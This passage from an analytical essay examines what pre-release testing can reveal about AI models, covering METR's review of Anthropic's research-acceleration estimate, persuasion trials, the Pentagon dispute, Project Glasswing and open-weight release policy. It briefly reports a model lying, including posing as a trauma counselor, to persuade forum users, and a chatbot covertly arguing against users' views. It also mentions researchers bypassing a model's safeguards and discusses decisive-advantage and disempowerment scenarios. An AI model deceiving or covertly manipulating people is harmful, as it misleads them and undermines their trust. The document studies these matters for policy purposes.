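Shortly before METR published its findings in November, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the hidden evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. That meets the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, but not if AI has to cause all of it. The threshold also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

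In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date.

In August, Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring account. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered unreleased models as well as public ones, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version that METR read gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that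 "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa.

METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR is right, because although the public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, a difference of 0.03 is meaningless when estimates from reasonable methods differ by more than one. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the company was to two, or how uncertain it was about which side it was on.

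A policy needs to specify what the company must do when the estimate is this uncertain. If Anthropic had to act as soon as a doubling became plausible, METR's review suggests that it should have acted by July. If it had to act only when the whole confidence interval was above two, it would not have had to act even in November, because the interval began at 1.5.

The estimates at least came early enough to influence decisions. Anthropic published figures with its models during the autumn. Mowshowitz notes that one system card in September estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times and that another put it at about 1.7. METR's study included unreleased models. Economists, by contrast, still disagree about how models released years ago have affected jobs.

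### Research that needs more than computers

If AI models doubled the pace of research at an AI company, they would not necessarily do the same in other sciences. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, can often check results automatically, and are unusually skilled at using AI models. Chemists and biologists have to wait for physical experiments.

Kwa's method can illustrate the difference. Suppose researchers at a drug company spend 10% of their time writing code, and AI increases the amount of code eightfold without helping with anything else. Each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.1, or about 1.23. Suppose also that the pace of drug discovery depends much more on experiments and clinical trials than on researchers' work, so labor has an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.55. The pace then rises by a factor of 1.23^0.3, or about 1.06, compared with 1.8 for AI research with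 the same increase in code.

These numbers are invented, and AI could help a drug company in other ways, such as by choosing better molecules to test. A mathematician needs no laboratory, so physical experiments would not limit the gain. Estimating the effect on a field requires knowing which part of the work is slow and whether the model helps with that part. An AI company knows this about its own research much better than about anyone else's.

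When METR judged whether Opus 4.6 could automate research in other fields, it relied partly on the lack of public reports that the model had done so. Such reports would have come from scientists already using the model, so METR could not have had this evidence before release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's own case drew substantially on internal tests of AI research, internal monitoring and the staff survey.

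## Political and military leverage

Governments follow research acceleration closely because a state whose laboratories pull ahead might be able to coerce others. A model can also give its owner leverage by persuading people or making them dependent on it. Before release, developers can test much of a model's persuasive ability but only a few components of national strength, such as the ability to break into computer networks. They can learn very little about how dependent people will become on the model.

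### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion is well suited to a trial because it can happen in minutes between two parties. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 online volunteers. In most of the experiments, each volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told the volunteers whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

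The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and earned bonuses for changing minds. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. In a separate experiment, volunteers could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

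The models' main advantage was volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Inaccurate claims also persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages to match the debaters', the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A developer could therefore make a model less persuasive by limiting the length of its replies, so a test of persuasion has to use the settings customers will get.

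Tests like these can also rank models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Laboratory tests can understate what an unscrupulous user would achieve. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two results for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated the model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from a Reddit debating forum. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the model argue on the forum itself, it ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing minds. The two tests measured different things, but in Zurich the model also lied freely, for example by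 posing as a trauma counselor, which few developers would allow in a trial.

### From one conversation to an election

A model's effect on an election depends on how many voters a campaign can get to talk to it, as well as on how much each conversation persuades them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

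*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates two steps in persuasion: a voter must receive a message and then accept it. A trial that pays people to talk to a model measures only acceptance. A forecast based only on these conversations would greatly overstate a chatbot's effect in daily use, where people can change the subject or close the window.

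The effects also fade. Hackenburg's team contacted its volunteers again after five to ten months and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments did not test this.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters how many voters engage and how far the effect fades. Some campaigns used AI text conversations before the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. If a campaign texts a million voters at those rates, 17,000 reply and about 2,550 have a long conversation. On the generous assumption that a 12.9-point effect means 12.9% of them switch to the campaign's candidate, the campaign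 gains about 330 votes. If the effect has faded to 1.9 points by election day, it gains about 50.

Even a few hundred votes can occasionally decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But the opposing campaign can text voters too, and its messages may cancel much of the gain, just as competition removed the ten firms' extra profit.

Voters may also learn to distrust AI persuaders. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may give selective information. In two experiments with 3,208 people, the warning reduced the models' influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a simple label had little effect, but showing people the chatbot's persuasive instructions before the conversation reduced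 its influence on all 60 issues tested. A real campaign would not volunteer its instructions, so this protection depends on laws or on the companies that host the models. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, add that participants in most studies have to hear the message and are never asked whether they consider such outreach legitimate. A campaign could lose more by offending voters with its use of AI than it gains by persuading them.

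Tadepalli finds little sign that AI persuasion affected the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the trials measured persuasion through conversation rather than advertisements. The low reply rate is more informative because it concerns conversations. Campaigns were also still learning how to use the technology. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes them as experimenting with systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day.

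AI persuasion may have its largest effects on small groups of decision-makers rather than in mass elections. A lobbyist who needs three votes on a committee has few people to reach and plenty of time to reach them. These conditions are closer to those of a persuasion trial, although the lobbyist's targets would be professionals who hear arguments from all sides and often know the person making them.

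### What OpenAI's rules now say about persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must now meet all five of the company's criteria to be tracked.

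Persuasion is easier to measure than some risks that OpenAI still tracks, so measurability was probably not the main obstacle to tracking it. The criteria that are harder for persuasion to meet are that the harm be severe and that it be instantaneous or irremediable. A small shift in opinion that fades within months does not seem to meet either one. The result of a close election is much harder to undo, but no test can show that a model will decide one.

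OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies, which its announcement of the change listed as its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The company's 1 September 2026 announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 framework, although Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming.

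A second OpenAI policy, its legal compliance document *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The policy defines three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand.

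OpenAI has a good case for monitoring, since a trial cannot show who will use a model for propaganda or how many people they will reach. But a company that detects an influence operation on its own servers may not know whether anyone believed the messages, and it may see only part of an operation that uses several companies' models. A short persuasion trial before release would at least show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, which would help the company decide how closely to monitor it.

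### A supplier and a state that both made threats

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political contest use the same company's models, the company can gain leverage by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Its power then comes from both sides' dependence on it. The economist Albert Hirschman described the general mechanism in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), where he explained that a country gains power over a trading partner when the partner would find the trade hard to replace.

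The tax authority that relies on a foreign company's model could find it hard to switch, even if a pre-release test on sample tax returns showed that a rival model was nearly as good. Switching means rewriting software, checking the new model's mistakes and perhaps rehiring people who know how to do the work by hand. Almost none of this is necessary on the day of release, but the amount of work grows as the authority reorganizes around the model. The supplier's leverage could therefore increase for years while the model's test scores stay the same.

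Anthropic and the Pentagon each put pressure on the other in their dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

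On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The exclusion also covered contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems, so Anthropic stood to lose more than its own contracts.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

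Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* also reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

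Anthropic could set terms only while the department found Claude hard to replace. The 180-day limit suggests the department expected removal to be slow but manageable. The state had more ways to apply pressure, because it could use procurement law against a company on its own territory. A foreign tax authority would have no such power over an American supplier, though its government might retaliate in other ways.

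Before Claude's release, an evaluator could have measured how well it analyzed intelligence reports. But the outcome so far has depended on factors outside such a test: contract terms, a procurement law, three judges and the resolve of two leaders.

### States that need their citizens less

AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes on their wages, staff government offices and serve in the army, and they can withhold all of this by striking, emigrating or refusing orders. If AI does most of this work, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens. This can happen without anyone seizing power, if officials replace clerks to save money and companies replace staff to keep up with competitors.

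Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need to tax or consult their populations. The comparison is open to dispute, because Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make them less democratic. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

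Another objection is that citizens have influence for reasons other than their labor. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies seek their support because they vote. But retired people rely on institutions that grew up while governments needed workers and soldiers, and it is uncertain how well those institutions would last without that need. Citizens who see the danger early could also strengthen courts and elections, or secure a share of the income from AI, while they still have bargaining power.

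Governments could plausibly face this pressure, but the argument includes no estimate of how strong it is or how soon it would matter. Testing a model before release can show which official tasks it can do, which helps only with the first step of the argument. Any forecast of the political effect would have to account for uncertainty about institutions as well as labor substitution.

### Spreading a technology or having it first

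In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it throughout their economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. This takes decades and depends on what Ding calls "skill infrastructure": the schools, professional standards and links between universities and industry that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

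Ding's cases include the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in much of the chemical industry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools, and the methods for using them, across many industries, and it became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry. Ding attributes America's continued lead largely to its wider adoption of computing, which its universities supported by training more software engineers.

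On this view, a test of the model alone reveals little about which country will benefit. A forecaster would learn more from how many firms use AI in their main work and how many people can adapt it. Developers can still test a few features that affect how far a model spreads, such as its running cost, its reliability and the expertise needed to use it. A cheap model that an ordinary engineer can operate might do more for a country than a slightly more capable one that needs a team of specialists.

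Ding's thesis is based on a small number of industrial revolutions, and AI may spread faster than machine tools did. It might also do some of the work that engineers would otherwise do to spread it.

Others expect a short lead in AI to be decisive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could compress decades of military research into a few years, so even a small lead would bring overwhelming military power.

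The argument depends on research acceleration, which can widen the technological gap between two countries even if the lead in calendar time stays the same. Suppose one country's laboratories are three months ahead of another's. At the 2024 pace of progress, that lead equals three months of 2024 research. If both countries double their pace, it equals six months of 2024 research, and at twenty times the pace, it equals five years.

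A technological advantage does not guarantee victory in war. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with much better technology defeated Iraq's large army and lost very few people. The military scholar Stephen Biddle offers a different explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). Biddle ran computer simulations of a tank battle from that war and found that, even with the same equipment, American losses would have been much higher if Iraqi units had made fewer mistakes. The technology made those mistakes far more damaging, but its effect would have been smaller without them.

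The leading country would also need factories and training to turn research into weapons, and would have to finish before its rival caught up, stole the model or attacked the data centers. A rival with nuclear missiles on submarines could still retaliate unless the new weapons could find and stop nearly all of them. These obstacles make a lead of a few months unlikely to be decisive against rivals with large nuclear arsenals, but they would give much less protection to a country without nuclear weapons.

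If the decisive-lead view is right, tests of the model matter a great deal. The most relevant tests would cover automated research, cyberattack and weapons design, parts of which OpenAI and Anthropic already test. But the tester would also need to know how good the rival's unreleased models are, and a developer has no lawful way to find out.

### War games and net assessment

Armed forces have long had to judge equipment before anyone has used it in war. One method is the war game, in which people play the opposing sides and umpires decide the results of their moves. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles describe a successful case in *American & British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919–1941* (1999). In the early 1920s, when the US Navy had almost no experience with aircraft carriers, officers at the Naval War College played games with imaginary ones. The games suggested that the number of aircraft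 a carrier could launch at once mattered greatly. Joseph Reeves, who had been at the college, later took command of the aircraft on the navy's first carrier and had the crew find ways to operate many more aircraft from it.

A government could test a new AI model in a similar way, by running one game in which neither side has the model, another in which only one side has it, and a third in which both do. Comparing the three would suggest how much of the advantage remains after a rival responds. Players might also find uses that the testers had not considered.

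The results would still depend on what the umpires assume the model can do. Each game also takes days of experts' time, so a government can play only a few. A few games can show that a reaction is possible, but not how likely it is. Using language models as players would allow thousands of games. Lamparth and colleagues tried this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) and found that the models broadly agreed with national security experts but differed significantly in the actions they chose, which could change the outcome of a crisis.

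Net assessment is slower and broader. Analysts compare two sides over many years, looking at factors such as training, supplies, allies, economies and decision-making habits. Andrew Marshall led the Pentagon's office for this work from 1973 to 2015. For AI, analysts would compare how many chips and power stations each country has, how quickly its army adopts new software, and how long it usually takes to match a foreign model. This covers much of what Ding considers important, and analysts can also use it to estimate how long a lead might last.

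Neither method fits easily into the days or weeks between training and release. A government could prepare the games and the assessment in advance and fill in the model's abilities when the test results arrive. But the developer has those results and the government has the intelligence about rivals, so they would have to share secrets with each other. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has probably made that harder.

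## What limited release can measure, and what open weights rule out

A developer that cannot learn enough in the weeks before release can release the model in stages and keep measuring. It can first use the model in its own work, then give selected partners access, then sell access to customers whose use it can track, and finally offer it to everyone. Later stages cover more people and more kinds of work, but the evidence takes longer to arrive and the release is harder to undo.

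Internal use mainly shows how much the model speeds up AI research. To find out what it does for anyone else, the developer needs people outside the company to use it.

### Fifty organizations looking for software flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to outside organizations that would use it to secure important software, because the model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

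Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. They had also learned that the slow part was now the human work of verifying each flaw, reporting it to the software's maintainers, and getting it repaired, rather than finding flaws. A test before release could have counted the flaws the model found in sample programs, but not shown how quickly the partners would fix them.

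### How much did the model add?

Ten thousand flaws would be strong evidence of an advantage if earlier models could not have found them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two months after the launch, examined the public evidence and separated two skills. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness.

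Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The skeptics who saw little difference between the two models were using results from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

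No benchmark was hard enough to measure how well the best models find flaws, so Epoch turned to public records from 21 organizations. They recorded 142% more high and critical flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws with an old model and a budget of $1 million, then 300 with a new model and $3 million. It can't tell whether the new model helped unless it also spends $3 million running the old one on the same code. Project Glasswing's public results lacked this kind of comparison, which an uplift trial includes.

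The partners' own accounts are inconclusive. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had reportedly already searched. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Curl is an extreme case, though, because there may have been little left to find.

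Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, so the practical gain was unclear. The model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. These advantages could still be worth a lot, because the partners were short of time to check flaws.

### Partners who gain from the test

Anthropic's partners were not typical users. Apple and Google have engineers who can check thousands of reported flaws, while a small hospital may have nobody to do this. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June, each of which had to meet security requirements. These requirements are sensible for a dangerous model, but they exclude careless organizations, whose experience would also be useful to a forecaster. The usage credits also make it harder to tell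 what partners would have paid for the model.

The partners may also gain the advantage that the developer is trying to measure. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as a "differential access program" limited to a few major technology companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, so early access could help them win customers from rivals that don't have the model. Like the one firm with exclusive access in the ten-firm example, they might report a large gain that would shrink once their rivals had the model too.

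A developer could get better evidence by choosing at random which organizations get access first. If 150 organizations qualify, it could admit 75 now and the rest two months later, give both groups the same budget, and have the second group use the previous model while it waits. The difference between the groups' results would show what the new model added for organizations of that kind. But the second group would stay less protected for two months, and Anthropic's purpose was to secure software quickly.

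### What paying customers reveal

Once a developer sells access, it can see what customers use the model for, whether they keep paying and how they respond to its price. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its next Mythos model with stronger safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that most paid plans would include the model for up to half of a customer's weekly usage until 7 July, after which customers would need credits. If use fell sharply after such a change, many customers probably did not think the model was worth the extra cost.

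These records, like Anthropic's index of how people use Claude, don't show whether an insurer that uses the model to settle claims has stopped hiring clerks.

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) notes that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

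An interruption like this could also serve as an experiment, because a firm that depends on a model should produce less without it. But customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, which was too short a time to reorganize around it. An interruption two years later would reveal much more about their dependence, but it would also harm them much more.

### A year of waiting for economic data

Wide release eventually produces evidence about jobs and productivity. Suppose an effect takes a year to appear in that evidence. That may be optimistic, since economists still disagree about the effects of models released years ago.

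At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found, the best time horizon grows over t months by a factor of 2^(t/3.6). Over a year, that is

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

If the trend continued, the best public models would go from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks, before anyone knew how today's models had affected employment. The evidence would still help economists estimate how quickly firms adopt AI, but it would describe models far weaker than those on sale by then.

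Meanwhile, open-weight models would be catching up. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capability index. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

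| Delay | Months | Growth in the best time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag on Epoch's general index | 4 | 2.2 times |
| Open-weight lag in cybersecurity, upper estimate | 7 | 3.8 times |
| Economic data, assumed | 12 | 10 times |

On these figures, an open-weight model as capable as the hosted one would appear five to eight months before the economic evidence. The developer could still withdraw its own model once that evidence arrived, but people could switch to the open one, so the withdrawal would achieve much less.

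The lag in practical use may be longer than the lag on tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. But they think newer Chinese models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. The US government's testing center, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

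Data from the customers of an expensive closed model could, by contrast, seriously underestimate what happens when an equally capable open model arrives at a much lower price, because many firms that would not pay for the first would pay for the second. On tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

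### After the weights are public

Publishing the weights ends staged release. The developer can no longer switch the model off, the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and it no longer has a central record of how the model is used. It may know how many times the model has been downloaded, but that is a poor measure of use, because one company might download it once and serve a million customers while another never runs it. Companies that host open models for others see part of the use, but AISI points out that people can also run copies on private systems that no one can monitor.

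Once a model's weights are open, other people can retrain it, for example to process insurance claims, or make it cheaper to run. The version that affects employment may therefore not have existed when the developer ran its tests.

Open weights do make it easier for outside researchers to study a model over a long period. As AISI notes, nobody can alter or retire a model that a user has downloaded, so an economist could study its effect on the same workplace for three years. The developer of a hosted model might replace it halfway through the study.

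A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Kimi K3 had already debuted when AISI wrote in July that the model's weights would follow at the end of the month. A few weeks of hosted use can reveal unexpected uses and show whether customers will pay, but that is far too short a time to reveal effects on jobs.

### The case for waiting

In a 1974 paper on developing natural land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why uncertainty can favor delaying an irreversible step. Suppose a developer thinks that publishing a model's weights has an 80% chance of producing a net benefit of 100 and a 20% chance of a net loss of 300. The expected value of publishing now is

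0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

Suppose instead that the developer waits six months, finds out which case it is in, and publishes only if the effect is good. If the delay costs 30 of the benefit, the expected value is

0.8 × 70 = 56.

Waiting is better in this example only because the developer learns something. If it learns nothing and publishes anyway, the expected value falls to 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 300 = −4. If a rival publishes an equally good model in the fourth month, much of the possible loss no longer depends on the developer's choice.

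The case for delaying an open-weights release is therefore stronger for misuse than for labor substitution. Six months is long enough to run a reasonable trial of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, but not to collect reliable employment data. A developer worried about jobs could keep the model hosted while collecting evidence, but that would take a year or more, and open models may catch up sooner.

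In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei opposes a ban on open weights but argues for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, but wants tests to settle the question. His greater worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. Publishing weights is irrelevant to that danger, since such a government could keep its best model secret.

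### The case for publishing

In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed a letter against restrictions on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the push followed the debut of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as leading American models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that open models let small firms and public institutions use advanced AI at lower cost, and that competition keeps a few companies from capturing the gains. A tax authority with its own copy of a model would also be much less exposed to a foreign supplier's threats.

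On this view, delay has a downside that is as hard to measure as the harm it might prevent. While a developer waits for evidence, its chosen partners and paying customers keep the advantage. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If uncertainty about economic effects were enough to justify a restriction, governments could restrict almost any capable model.

This rule can act too late, because the weights may have been public for a year by the time anyone demonstrates a harm to employment. Several of the letter's signatories also have a commercial interest in open models, since they sell the chips and computing services those models run on. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models, though Amodei denies that protecting this business is the goal.

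The two sides also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the organization SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. A result Epoch AI reported in October supports Papadatos. GLM 5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each, so users were still exposed even though defenders had found and fixed the flaws first.

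Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own because most of the capable ones are Chinese. An American developer that holds back its weights does not stop people from using open models, and may leave them with less safe ones.

### Official policy on open weights

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. It focused on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older technologies already pose.

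The White House went further in August 2026 with a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the system covers only closed models. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it remained unpublished after officials had finalized it. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that open models might have to undergo review later if they make a breakthrough in capability. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers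 to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

The exemption means that the government does not review open-weight models, even though developers cannot withdraw them after release. This is easier to defend while closed models remain several months ahead, because reviewers will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities before an open one appears. It becomes harder to defend if the gap closes, or if people modify an open model in ways that no reviewer has tried. Reviewers also select models for their hacking skills, so a model that could replace every claims clerk in the country but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review even if its weights were closed.
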